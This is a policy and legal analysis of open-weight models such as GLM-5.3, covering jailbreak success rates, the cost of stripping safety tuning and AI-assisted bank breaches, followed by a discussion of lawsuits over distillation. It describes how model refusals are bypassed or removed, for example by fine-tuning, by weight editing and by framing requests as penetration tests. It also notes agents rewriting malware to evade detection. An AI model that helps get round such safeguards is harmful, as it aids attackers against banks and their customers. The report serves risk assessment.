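The length of the gap matters mostly to defenders, because it is roughly how long they can use a restricted model before attackers can download a similar one. Finding 10,000 vulnerabilities in that time is useful, but developers must still fix each one, and users must install the updates. Epoch AI's Firefox test used flaws that the developers had already fixed.

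### How easily users can get past its refusals

Fasano and colleagues tested GLM-5.3's safeguards in simulated attacks. Simple techniques got past the safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on.

That comparison fairly describes what an attacker would face, but it reflects the effect of filters as well as refusals. A safeguarded Claude model has both safety tuning and outside filters, and DeepSeek's own tests of R1 showed how much difference an outside filter can make. GLM-5.3's weights come without such a filter. Some of the gap therefore comes from publishing the weights, and would remain even if Zhipu had trained its model to refuse as carefully as Anthropic does.

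CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 suggests that Zhipu did not try to stop the model from helping with cyber exploits. It found that the model's safeguards "allow assistance with agentic cyber exploit development", so a user would not have needed a jailbreak to get that help. The safeguards also blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models it was compared with. But GLM-5.2 appeared more resistant to jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested, which shows that Zhipu had done some safety work.

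Security teams have a legitimate reason to ask a model for exploits, which they use to prove that a flaw is serious and to check that a fix works. But a request from a bank's security staff may read exactly like one from a thief, and the model can't verify who is asking. OpenAI and Anthropic deal with this by registering users. A developer that publishes weights can't do this, so it has to choose between refusing defenders and helping thieves. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can also benefit defenders.

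### What it costs to remove them

CAISI notes that users who run any open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however well it resists jailbreaks. In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees wrote in the foreword to their report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, that people can strip GLM-5.3's safeguards "for a few thousand dollars in compute".

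The chairmen cite no source for the figure there. The sentences before it draw on Anthropic's tests and the CAISI assessment, so it may come from one of those, or from the AI developers and security executives the committees consulted. Readers therefore can't tell whether it is based on an actual attempt or is an estimate, or how completely the refusals would be removed.

The amount is plausible, though. Jahan and Sun made an 8-billion-parameter model much less safe with about $12 of fine-tuning, and they were not even trying to remove its refusals. GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion parameters, 40 times as many. If the cost rose in proportion, the same training would come to

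$$\$12 \times \frac{320}{8} = \$480 .$$

The full GLM-5.3 is also larger than Flash, and large models need many chips working together, which adds overhead. A reasonable guess is that it would cost a competent team a few thousand dollars. That could be too high, because most uncensored models now rely on altering the weights directly, which needs little or no training.

The price also matters less than it seems, because only one person has to pay it. If somebody spends $3,000 and shares the result, 1,000 other people can download it for free. According to Le Fil IA, unlocked versions of GLM-5.3 were circulating online by the end of September, about a month after the release.

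### The South Korean bank breaches

The chairmen call the attacks in South Korea "an early warning". Over a few days starting in late September 2026, someone broke into the systems of several of the country's banks and other financial companies, apparently with the help of AI. The attacks came to light on 30 September. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, reports that they affected at least seven institutions and at least 68,000 people, and calls them the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector.

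Shinhan Bank reported about 25,000 affected customers, KB Kookmin Bank 119 and Hana Bank 89, according to *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee Hyo-jin, 2026). More than 40,000 of the victims must therefore have been customers of the other companies. The data exposed at Shinhan included names, phone numbers, annual incomes and loan limits, which could help a fraudster pose convincingly as a lender.

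Most public information about the method comes from the American security company CrowdStrike, which examined files from the attacker's servers. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) reports its findings. The attacker used ARTEX, an open-source tool from China for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. ARTEX can scan for flaws and work out a route into the system by itself, but it needs a language model for reasoning. The attacker mainly used DeepSeek v4.1-flash, and used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 to a lesser extent.

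The use of ARTEX and of these models is fairly well supported, since Korean investigators also found traces of ARTEX. Who the attacker is remains unclear. CrowdStrike thinks the attacker is probably a Chinese speaker who wants money, but it has only moderate confidence, and part of its reasoning is that ARTEX, which anyone can download, comes from China. By 8 October the police had not settled whether they were looking for one person or an organized group (Lee Hyo-jin (2026), in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*).

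The attacker behind the breaches may have had some training. In one session, they asked for help with a résumé for a 26-year-old security researcher who had studied at a technical university in Guangdong, though those details may not have been their own. This makes the attacker a doubtful example of President Lee Jae Myung's claim that AI now lets people hack "with ease even without specialized skills", even if the claim is true in general.

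Nothing reported so far suggests that the attack depended on a model's lack of refusals. CrowdStrike named ordinary released models, not uncensored versions. One of them, Grok 4.6, is a closed American model whose provider's safeguards evidently did not prevent the attacker from using it. The attacker ran GLM-5.3 and Grok through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and CrowdStrike also found requests to "Claude" about marketplaces for stolen Korean data. It is unclear whether Claude itself received those requests, because the attacker was using Anthropic's program with other companies' models. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) lists Claude among the attacker's tools.

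A penetration-testing tool would also weaken any refusals the models had, because it presents each step as part of a security test. A model that refused to help with such tests would be useless to the professionals who need it. Refusals might have stopped the attacker only if the model could somehow tell that the banks had not given permission.

It is also unknown whether the attacker ran DeepSeek's model privately or through an online service. The operator of an online service could have noticed thousands of requests about Korean banks and closed the account, whereas nobody else would have seen the requests on a private machine.

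The banks' own weaknesses also contributed. The attacker got in through supporting systems, including a loan inquiry service for outside brokers and a mobile system for employees. *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (Park, 2026) describes intense scrutiny of the sector's security after the breaches. The authorities began to consider loosening rules on network separation so that banks could use more AI for defence. The breaches are good evidence that cheap open-weight models are useful to criminals, but they provide very little evidence about what would have happened if those models had refused more often.

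### How much a capable model adds

The Korean attacker could have used other tools or models, or worked more slowly by hand. Uplift is the difference the model makes compared with those alternatives, and investigators of a real crime cannot measure it directly.

In one example Anthropic reports, engineers on its staff with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening to find a way to take control of a program remotely, and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. That is a large gain for people who could not have written one themselves. But they were software engineers with unrestricted access to a model that the public could not use, and Anthropic does not report how often such attempts failed.

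Anthropic's September report on misuse describes real attackers. One group of criminals, suspected to be affiliates of a collective called ShinyHunters, went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another break-in, AI agents did nearly all the work of copying login data from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. Anthropic thinks campaigns like these would have required many skilled people a year earlier. It is well placed to see what the attackers asked for, but it cannot observe how they would have managed without AI.

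All of those attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, closed models with refusals, filters and account checks, so serious misuse doesn't require a model without refusals. Anthropic eventually found and disrupted these operations, but no developer can do that when a criminal runs a copy of the model on their own computer. Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos apart from the distillation case.

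The best experiment in biology found much less uplift. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. Unlike Anthropic's examples, this trial had a comparison group, so it deserves more weight as evidence about uplift. But it tested models from mid-2025, which are now far behind the best ones, and a trial of this size can miss a moderate effect.

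The results could also reflect a difference in how the work is done. A cyber agent can carry out the attack itself, see what went wrong and try again within seconds. A biology novice has to work by hand, and may know the right step but perform it badly. Uplift in the two fields shouldn't be expected to match, so the trial is reassuring about laboratory work with older models but provides little evidence about hacking with GLM-5.3.

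Distillation could raise dangerous ability in either field even when the training data barely touches the subject, as Anthropic says its own research found. The nearest public measurement comes from chemistry, where *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (January 2026) reports that open models closed about 40% of the gap in hazardous ability with an unrestricted frontier model. If this holds more widely, a provider can't keep other models from learning dangerous skills from its own model just by refusing dangerous questions. But a model that gets better at chemistry or programming in general will also get better at the harmful parts, however it was trained, so some of this risk comes with any capable open-weight model.

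About a month after GLM-5.3's release, Nathan Lambert of Interconnects argued that little had visibly changed, and that even an open release of Mythos Preview in April would have been "more or less fine". He expected attacks to accelerate, but not to jump suddenly. He had a point about the more dramatic predictions, such as a podcast host's claim in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals got hold of Mythos.

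By the end of October, developers had disclosed a wave of critical vulnerabilities in popular software, which people began to call "Black October", and reports of break-ins had increased. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) is less sure of his earlier argument but largely stands by it. He says he is "nervous about it" and is not a cyber expert, but points out that an exploit is only one step in an attack. In Epoch AI's Firefox test, for example, a real attacker would still have to get people to visit the malicious page.

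Neither version of his argument isolates the effect of open weights. Defenders find and disclose vulnerabilities too, so a sudden increase could mean the software is getting safer. Attackers were also using closed models, which improved over the same months. And a few weeks is too short for most stolen data or hidden access to come to light.

### Does safety tuning matter if people can remove it?

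Safety tuning can still be useful even if a few thousand dollars removes a model's refusals and the result is free to copy. It won't stop some users, but others never look for an altered copy.

A casual user has no special skill and only a passing interest in doing harm. Think of an angry teenager who asks for help breaking into a school's computers. A refusal may well end the matter, because many people won't spend an evening looking for a way around it. The barrier is low for small models, since programs such as Ollama can install an uncensored one with a single command. It is higher for a model like GLM-5.3. Even when compressed to half a byte for each parameter, the Flash version takes up

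$$320 \text{ billion} \times 0.5 \text{ bytes} = 160 \text{ GB}$$

of memory, several times what an ordinary laptop has. Most casual users will therefore reach it through an online service, which usually runs the model as its developer released it. OpenRouter, for example, listed hardly any uncensored models in late 2025. As long as that remains typical, the refusals that a developer trains into a large model will reach most of the people who use it.

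This protection weakens as models improve. If developers keep fitting more ability into smaller models, as DeepSeek did when it distilled R1, a laptop will eventually run a model as capable as GLM-5.3 is now. Casual users could then choose from a list of uncensored copies.

Skilled criminals are different because they have money, patience and a reason to persist. In June, about a week after GLM-5.2's release, users of Russian-language hacking forums were already discussing how easy it was to get around the model's limits, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). For a group that extorts large companies, a few thousand dollars is a minor expense, and safety tuning might delay it by a day or two.

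Criminal hackers gain mostly privacy from open weights. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that private AI agents could transform criminal hacking because they help with so many parts of it at once. A criminal could run a team of agents that break into networks and expand their access, and only check on them occasionally. If those agents ran on Claude, their requests would pass through Anthropic's systems, where monitoring could flag them. This monitoring is far from perfect, since one stolen access key still gave an attacker about three weeks of use. But even perfect refusals in an open-weight model would not replace it.

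State hackers have the least reason to care about refusals. They can alter a model themselves, train one without safety tuning, or combine several models. A suspected Chinese state group apparently combined models in attacks on governments and companies in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan. Deepwatch, a security company, says the group used DeepSeek V4 Pro for planning and Claude Code to carry out commands. Anthropic's report describes a suspected Russian state group that used Claude to target more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its agents rewrote the group's malware whenever security software detected it. If a state can get this much from a closed American model, removing refusals from an open one adds little to what it can do, though it makes the work harder for outsiders to notice.

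Safety tuning therefore works best against the people who are least able to cause a catastrophe. It is still valuable, because there are far more of these people and their smaller crimes add up to a lot of harm. It also protects people who have no bad intentions, such as someone in a crisis who asks a chatbot about suicide, or a business that offers the unaltered model to its customers. Safety tuning takes so few examples that a company that can afford to train GLM-5.3 can also afford to teach it to refuse.

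Refusals do not make a dangerous model safe to publish, because someone will probably remove them within weeks. A developer who wants to know how much a release could help criminals should therefore test the model with its refusals removed. Training that makes refusals harder to remove could change this, but nobody has shown that it would hold for long against a determined group with its own copy of the weights.

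Cybersecurity is the hardest field to set rules for. In November, Epoch AI's newsletter described its test as one in which an open-weight model hacked six versions of a browser with more than 200 million users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The same ability would let a small company test its own products for the price of a laptop, and Lambert argues that open models provide balance between attackers and defenders. If models strictly refused such requests, skilled criminals could remove the refusals, but honest users who don't know how would lose the help. For these requests, registering users, as the closed providers do, separates attackers from defenders much better than refusals.

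## Whether a provider could win a lawsuit over a distilled model

As of early December 2026, no AI provider appears to have sued anyone for distilling its models. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, found that providers had suspended some accounts for breaking their terms, but none had sought damages or a court order. Tishler (2026), in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, knew of no published decision on the subject as of May. Some claims may have stayed private because the providers' standard contracts send most disputes to arbitration instead of court.

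The providers have had opportunities to sue. Tishler reports that Elon Musk, under cross-examination in his lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. xAI is American, so OpenAI could sue it far more easily than a company in China. In a letter to senators, Anthropic accused Alibaba of breaching its terms of service but of nothing "definitively illegal", according to Gizmodo's *Everyone Wants to Build AI Using Someone Else's Work*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies had begun sharing information to detect distillation campaigns.

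Henderson and Lemley think providers have held back because they could easily lose. To see why, suppose an American provider sues a developer that bought access, collected a million answers, trained a student on them and published the weights. The developer paid $2 million for the answers, and the provider says the student has cost it $50 million in profits. (These figures are invented.)

### What the developer promised

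The developer accepted the provider's terms when it opened its account, so the obvious claim is breach of contract. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) and OpenAI's agreement for businesses all ban using the service to develop competing models.

| Contract | What the customer must not do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, for businesses | Access the service "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models" |
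| OpenAI, for businesses (May 2025 version) | Use output "to develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services" |
| OpenAI, for individuals (January 2026) | "Use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI" |
| Google, for the Gemini API (March 2026) | "use the Services to develop models that compete with the Services" |

OpenAI replaced its business agreement in January 2026, and the new version may differ in its details.

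The differences in wording could decide a case. A developer might use the model as an ordinary programming assistant for a year, save the answers, and only then decide to train on them. That would break OpenAI's ban, which covers what customers do with the output. Anthropic's ban depends on why the customer accessed the service, so the developer could argue that it had no plan to build a competitor when it collected the answers.

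The word "compete" is also vague. A free general-purpose chatbot plainly competes with Claude or GPT, but a small model that only translates into Lao may not. OpenAI's *Business Terms* (2023) followed the ban with a list of models that customers could develop, and the May 2025 agreement still mentions a "Permitted Exception".

None of the four bans mentions safeguards, so training a student model that refuses harmful requests as reliably as its teacher breaches them just as much as training one that never refuses.

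A contract normally binds only the people who agreed to it. If the developer bought the answers from a reseller, it may never have accepted the provider's terms. The reseller has breached those terms, since Anthropic bans unapproved resale and OpenAI bans trading in access keys. But resellers are hard to find and may have little money to pay damages. The provider could still sue the developer for persuading the reseller to break its contract, but it would have to prove that the developer knew about the contract and meant to cause the breach.

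Even a developer with its own OpenAI account might avoid liability if it trained on other people's conversations, as Vicuna's team did. OpenAI's business agreement says that replies generated for other users are not the customer's output, so the developer could argue that the ban on using "Output" doesn't cover those replies.

### How much money the provider could recover

Anthropic's standard contract protects a distiller surprisingly well. It excludes lost profits and limits each side's damages to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The only exception covers certain claims by third parties, so the limit also applies to a customer who trains a competing model. In the example, the provider could recover at most $2 million of its $50 million loss.

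Businesses usually include limits on damages to protect themselves from their customers, but this one protects both sides equally. Anthropic could argue that the limit is invalid. California law governs its contracts with customers outside Europe, and in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025) the state's supreme court refused to let parties limit damages for intentional wrongs. But the court still allowed such limits for a breach of contract that violates no other legal duty, even if the breach is deliberate. A developer that paid under its own name would probably benefit from the limit, while one that lied about its identity might not.

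Under OpenAI's more carefully written May 2025 agreement, a customer that breaks the rule on competing models can owe lost profits, and the limit of 12 months' fees does not apply if the misconduct was wilful. If OpenAI were the provider in the example, it could ask for the full $50 million. Its terms for individuals limit only what OpenAI owes, so they set no limit on what a developer owes for collecting answers through personal ChatGPT accounts.

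The provider would still have to prove its loss. It already received $2 million for the answers, and it couldn't use downloads to count lost customers, because many people who try a free model would never have paid for a closed one. It would also have to show that some customers left because of what the student learned from its answers. The developer would reply that its model was good for other reasons, and could cite the finance experiment by Yu and colleagues, in which a model learned as much from its own corrected answers as from DeepSeek's.

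The provider may also have trouble proving that the developer trained on the answers. Musk told the court that it was standard practice "to use other AIs to validate your AI". Tishler points out that validation and distillation can look alike from outside, since both involve large numbers of structured requests and saved replies. The provider's records show what the developer collected but not what it did with the text. If the case reaches discovery, the provider can demand the developer's training data and internal messages. The developer could make similar demands of the provider, which may be one reason providers hesitate to sue.

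A court order might be more useful to a provider than damages. Anthropic's terms allow either side to seek one despite the arbitration clause, and OpenAI's terms for individuals make a similar exception. A judge could order the developer to stop collecting answers, delete its dataset and take down the weights. Such an order would help much more before release than after thousands of people have copies.

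### Whether copyright law overrides the contract

Even a clear breach of contract might not be enough to win. Copyright is federal law in the United States, while contracts mostly come under state law. Congress does not let states create rights equivalent to copyright, so a federal judge can reject a contract claim as "preempted" if it has much the same effect.

Henderson and Lemley argue that preemption threatens many of the providers' claims. They think that copyright mostly does not protect a model's answers or its weights, so there may be nothing for a provider to license. A provider that uses its contract to control who may copy the answers would give itself something close to a copyright in text that the law leaves free for anyone to use. They compare this to a dictionary publisher that tries to control how readers use a word they looked up. They expect bans on competing models to do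 even worse in court than bans on harmful uses, because the former also restrict competition.

*X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024) supports their view. X, formerly Twitter, sued a business that collected and sold public posts in breach of X's terms. William Alsup, a federal judge in California, held that copyright law overrode the claims about copying and selling the posts. X's users owned the copyright in their posts, so enforcing the terms would have given X control over other people's work. In the same ruling, Alsup rejected the claims about access to X's computers because X had not described any real harm to them.

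The best reply comes from *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a case about telephone listings. A man bought a cheap consumer version of a phone directory on disc and put the listings online commercially, although its licence allowed only non-commercial use. Copyright did not protect the listings, but a federal appeals court in Chicago enforced the licence because a contract, unlike a copyright, binds only the people who make it. The seller had not taken the facts away from the public, since anyone else could compile the same numbers.

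A provider could make the same argument. Everyone except its customers remains free to use the text, and other companies can build their own models. Its position is also better than X's in one respect, because X tried to control posts that users had written and published, while the provider produced its answers for a customer that had promised not to train a competitor on them. If a business can charge less for a phone directory because the buyer promises not to resell it, a provider should be able to sell cheap access on a similar condition.

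Other courts have not followed *ProCD*. In 2022 the federal appeals court in New York rejected a contract claim by Genius, a website that accused Google of copying its song lyrics. Henderson and Lemley note that the law on copying depends on where in the country the case is heard. The provider in the example would probably sue in California, where Alsup's decision is not binding on other judges but would still carry weight.

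California also has an unusually strict law against contracts that stop people from doing business. For agreements between companies, its supreme court held in *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020) that judges should ask whether the restriction harms competition more than it helps. A provider could defend its ban on distillation as protecting an expensive investment. That defence is harder to make if all the leading providers impose the same ban, because a developer then has no strong closed model whose outputs it may train on.

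Henderson and Lemley also want many of these terms to fail for policy reasons. They say the terms discourage honest research, and they would rather have legislators decide which uses of AI to restrict. They admit that providers would then have fewer ways to prevent harmful misuse. Losing the bans on competing models would do little to weaken that protection, since those bans apply to safe and unsafe student models alike. The concern about research is more persuasive, because experiments like the ones at Berkeley and Stanford in 2023 involved training models on OpenAI's answers.

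That conclusion is probably too strong when a commercial developer knowingly breaks its promise on a large scale. The provider could still lose, but it would have a serious argument under *ProCD*. Even so, a provider with Anthropic's terms might spend more on lawyers than it could recover.

### The Fastcase case

A dispute between two legal research companies may show how judges treat contracts that restrict AI training. On 26 November 2025, Fastcase sued Alexi Technologies in a federal court in Washington. According to Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight*, Fastcase licensed its database of legal materials to Alexi in 2021 and now accuses Alexi of breaching the licence by using the data to train and run a commercial AI research product.

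In this case, as in the provider's claim, a customer paid for information, allegedly used it to build a commercial rival, and is accused of breaking its contract. Proskauer expects the outcome to depend partly on how the court reads broad words such as "training", "internal research" and "publication". A developer would similarly dispute the meaning of "compete".

Fastcase has some advantages over an AI provider. Its heavily tagged database may reflect enough human creative choices for copyright to protect parts of it. It also had its own licence agreement with the defendant, whereas few developers negotiate the terms of a standard API account. An AI provider is therefore likely to lose on preemption if Fastcase does. Even if Fastcase wins, the provider would still have to persuade a judge that machine-written answers deserve similar treatment.

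In the court's first ruling, on 18 December 2025, the judge refused Alexi's request for an emergency order to keep its access to Fastcase's updated data, calling the harm Alexi predicted "too speculative", as Proskauer reports. The judge did not decide whether Alexi had broken the licence, so the ruling is weak evidence of either side's chances.

The Association of Corporate Counsel, which represents companies' in-house lawyers, has similarly accused a competitor of training an AI tool called Lloyd on the association's materials, according to Law360's *In-House Atty Org. Says Rival Ripped Off Data For AI Tool*. So organizations that own human-made material are testing these questions in court before the AI providers do.

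### Who owns a machine's answers

A copyright claim would avoid preemption and could be brought against people who never signed a contract. But the provider would need to own a copyright, and it probably doesn't.

Lawyers at Winston & Strawn, cited by TechInformed, concluded that an AI company probably has no copyright in its models' outputs, even if it can prove distillation. In January 2025, the US Copyright Office confirmed that copyright requires a human author and that writing a prompt does not make someone the author of the reply. A federal appeals court also required a human author in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), which concerned a picture that the applicant said a machine had made on its own.

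The provider's staff did not choose the words of any particular answer, which weakens the argument that they are its authors because they designed the model and trained it to answer in a particular style. The provider has a more plausible claim to text that its employees wrote and the model repeated, such as a standard refusal or the model's hidden instructions. Such text would be a tiny part of most training sets, and a developer could delete it.

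Providers have also given away whatever rights they might have had. OpenAI assigns the output to its customers, and still does in the version of its terms dated January 2026, according to the archive ConductAtlas's page on *OpenAI Business Terms*. Anthropic assigns the output only if the customer complies with its terms, so it could argue that a customer who trains a competing model never received the rights, though this only helps if there were any rights to assign.

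Copyright in the teacher's weights wouldn't help the provider much either. Henderson and Lemley say a court could treat weights as purely functional, and copyright does not protect functional things. The developer of the distilled model also never had a copy of the teacher's weights.

If a court did find that copyright protected the answers, the developer would claim fair use, which allows some copying without permission. AI providers use the same defence when writers and publishers sue them over training data. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), Judge Alsup accepted it for training Claude on books, but not for keeping pirated copies in a permanent library. A provider that had used this defence would have to explain why training on other people's text is fair use but training on its own model's answers is not.

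The provider could argue that the student model competes with its teacher, while Claude doesn't replace a novel. *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* gives this argument some support. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write short summaries of points of law called headnotes. Ross built a competing search tool and trained it on questions and answers that a contractor had prepared using Westlaw. In February 2025, a federal judge ruled that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes and rejected its fair use defence, mainly because Ross wanted to build a competitor.

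Ross's training material came from a rival's product through an intermediary, as it would for a student model trained on a reseller's logs. But the headnotes were written by people rather than by a model. The judge also stressed that Ross's tool did not generate text, so the reasoning may not apply to a chatbot. An appeals court in Philadelphia agreed in 2025 to review whether the headnotes were original enough for copyright and whether Ross's use was fair, so the trial judge's ruling is not final on either question.

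### Whether the answers contain a trade secret

Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* said that AI companies often rely on trade secret law because other intellectual property rights protect their technology poorly. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't generally know it and can't easily find it out. Its owner must take reasonable steps to keep it secret. To win a lawsuit, the owner must also prove misappropriation, which usually means that someone obtained the secret by improper means or used it knowing that someone else had obtained it that way.

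The teacher's weights and training methods fit this definition, but the developer took neither. The answers fit it poorly, because it is hard for a provider to claim a secret in text that it sends to any paying customer to keep or publish. Anthropic even classes the answers as the customer's confidential information.

The provider could instead argue that the secret is the model's learned ability as a whole, which it lets people use but never releases. Tishler quotes a version of this theory. The theory describes the model's commercial value well, but it requires a court to accept that a developer can take a secret without seeing it. It also covers a lot of ordinary research that is normally legal, such as a software company studying a competitor's product and building one that behaves similarly.

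US law specifically permits reverse engineering, which means studying a product to learn how it works. A developer that used its own name and paid for every answer would argue that this is all it did. The provider would reply that its terms forbid reverse engineering. But the federal statute lists breaking a duty of secrecy as an improper means of acquiring a trade secret, and a promise not to build a competitor is not a promise to keep something secret. Tishler calls it an open question whether breaking such terms can turn ordinary reverse engineering into misappropriation.

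*Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a case about insurance quotes, helps the provider more. The defendants used a program to collect more than 43 million quotes in four days from a website that anyone could visit. Although no single quote was secret, a federal appeals court in Atlanta held that taking so many could be improper, because a program can collect far more than any person could. The court left open whether these defendants had broken the law. Tishler thinks a court could easily apply the same reasoning to distillation.

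That may be too optimistic for answers bought through a programming interface. Compulife offered its website to people looking up a few quotes at a time, but providers sell programming interfaces so that software can send requests automatically. A customer that sends a million requests is using the product as intended and paying more. The comparison works better for the ChatGPT app, where OpenAI forbids automatic collection of output. Compulife also had an existing database, and each quote revealed part of it, whereas a language model creates its answers when somebody asks.

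A provider would have a much stronger claim if a developer had tricked its model into revealing hidden reasoning traces, as OpenAI reportedly accused DeepSeek of doing. The provider could then point to specific information it had kept secret and show how the developer got around its protections.

A provider also needs more than suspicion to begin a trade secret case. xAI sued OpenAI for allegedly obtaining its secrets through former employees. A federal judge in California dismissed the case, even after xAI had rewritten its complaint once, because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the secrets (Law360, *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*). A provider accusing a developer of distillation would at least have its own account records, so it could describe in detail what the developer collected.

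### False accounts and stolen keys

The provider has a stronger case if the developer lied to get access, because the trade secret statute lists misrepresentation among the improper means of acquiring a secret. A company that claims to be a small American software business to get around a ban on Chinese customers has misrepresented itself. The case is less certain if the company uses its own name and hides only its plans. Either way, the provider must still show that the answers contained a trade secret.

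A developer's use of false identities could also support a fraud claim, which doesn't require a trade secret or a copyright. The provider would argue that it would never have served the developer if it had known the truth. Courts might still find that copyright law overrides part of the claim, but that is less likely when the complaint is about deception. A fraud claim also has a better chance of avoiding the limit on damages in Anthropic's contract, because *New England Country Foods* concerned intentional wrongs of this kind.

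The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, lets victims sue people who access a computer without authorization. It would not help a provider much against a developer that paid for access under its own name. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer had not broken this law when he took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. He was entitled to see the information, even though his purpose was improper. By the same reasoning, a paying customer who plans to train a competing model still has authorized access.

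A case over a stolen access key is much easier to make, because the developer has no permission of its own and is using someone else's credential. Returning after a ban can also count as unauthorized access. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court in California found that a company broke the law by continuing to collect data from Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop and tried to block it. A provider could therefore strengthen a future case by sending a clear written notice when it closes an account, if it knows whom to notify.

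The Act mainly compensates for technical harm, such as the cost of investigating a break-in and repairing systems. The provider could recover what it spent on tracing false accounts, but probably not the $50 million it lost to a competing model. Victims of stolen keys and credit cards, including customers billed for somebody else's requests, may have simpler claims than the provider.

Henderson and Lemley also see limited use for the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. The act bans breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, which doesn't fit well if the answers behind the lock have no copyright.

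### The position in the European Union

A provider suing in Europe would also struggle to establish a property right in its model's answers. EU copyright protects an author's own intellectual creation, so machine-written answers with no human creative input probably don't qualify. A separate EU right protects databases that took substantial investment, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *British Horseracing Board v. William Hill* (2004) that money spent creating the data doesn't count. A provider spends mainly on producing answers, so this right is unlikely to cover them either.

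The contract claim looks stronger in the EU than in the United States. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), a price comparison website collected Ryanair's flight data in breach of the airline's terms. The Court of Justice held that if neither copyright nor the database right protects a database, EU database law does not stop its owner from restricting use by contract. This is nearly the opposite of Alsup's reasoning in the X case. National contract and competition law could still cause problems for the provider.

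EU trade secret law also permits reverse engineering, but only by someone with no valid legal duty to refrain from it. A contractual ban therefore helps a provider more than it does under the American statute. Anthropic's customers in the EU contract with its Irish company under Irish law, and an arbitrator in Dublin decides their disputes. The limit of 12 months' fees applies to them too, so a stronger claim would not necessarily win more money.

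### People who download the student

Thousands of people may download the distilled model without having an account with the provider. They made no promise to the provider, so the provider has no contract claim against them. A downloader who uses Claude for other work is probably safe too, since Anthropic's ban concerns what customers do with their access to Claude. Anthropic also forbids customers to help anyone else train a competing model, but using a finished model doesn't obviously count as helping to train it.

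A provider is unlikely to have a copyright claim against people who use a distilled model if nobody owns the answers used to train it. The developer's licence for the distilled model does not change this. R1's MIT License, for instance, covers only DeepSeek's own rights. It can't grant permission on OpenAI's behalf, but users need that permission only if OpenAI owns something in the model.

Trade secret law creates the most uncertainty. A person can be liable for using a secret if they "knew or had reason to know" that someone else obtained it improperly. Tishler imagines a startup that builds a product on an open model and later learns that the model's developer distilled it from a closed one. The startup had no part in the distillation, and it isn't clear how much it should have investigated beforehand.

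A company that starts using Qwen or Kimi today can't easily claim ignorance of the accusations, since Anthropic and three US agencies have published them. But the accusations aren't proof, and the provider would also have to show that the downloaded weights still contain a secret. Information normally stops being a trade secret once it is public, even if the person who published it acted illegally. The developer could owe damages for destroying the secret, but people who download the weights months later have a good argument that no secret remained.

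A business worried about legal risk can ask the developer where the model's training data came from and keep a record of the answer. It can also choose a model whose developer publishes its data, as the Allen Institute does for Olmo. For most users, the practical risk is losing future updates if a court orders the developer or a hosting site to withdraw the model. A provider is unlikely to sue a researcher or hobbyist with a copy on a laptop, because it would gain almost nothing.

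### A developer in China

If the developer is in China, the provider must first prove which company was behind the accounts. The tracing Anthropic describes may be enough to justify closing an account, but a company facing a $50 million claim would dispute every step of it. The company could say that employees acted on their own, or that a reseller mixed the company's traffic with someone else's.

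Arbitration awards are easier to enforce in China than American court judgments. China and the United States both belong to the New York Convention, a treaty under which courts enforce arbitration awards from other member countries, with some exceptions. They have no similar treaty for court judgments. Chinese courts have enforced some American judgments for money since 2017, but they have much more discretion to refuse them. An order to take down a model would be even harder to enforce.

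To use the treaty, the provider would need a valid arbitration agreement, which is harder to prove when the accounts were opened under false identities. The developer could say that it never agreed to arbitrate and that the provider should pursue whoever opened the accounts. Using a false identity strengthens a fraud claim, but it could weaken the provider's best way of collecting money in China.

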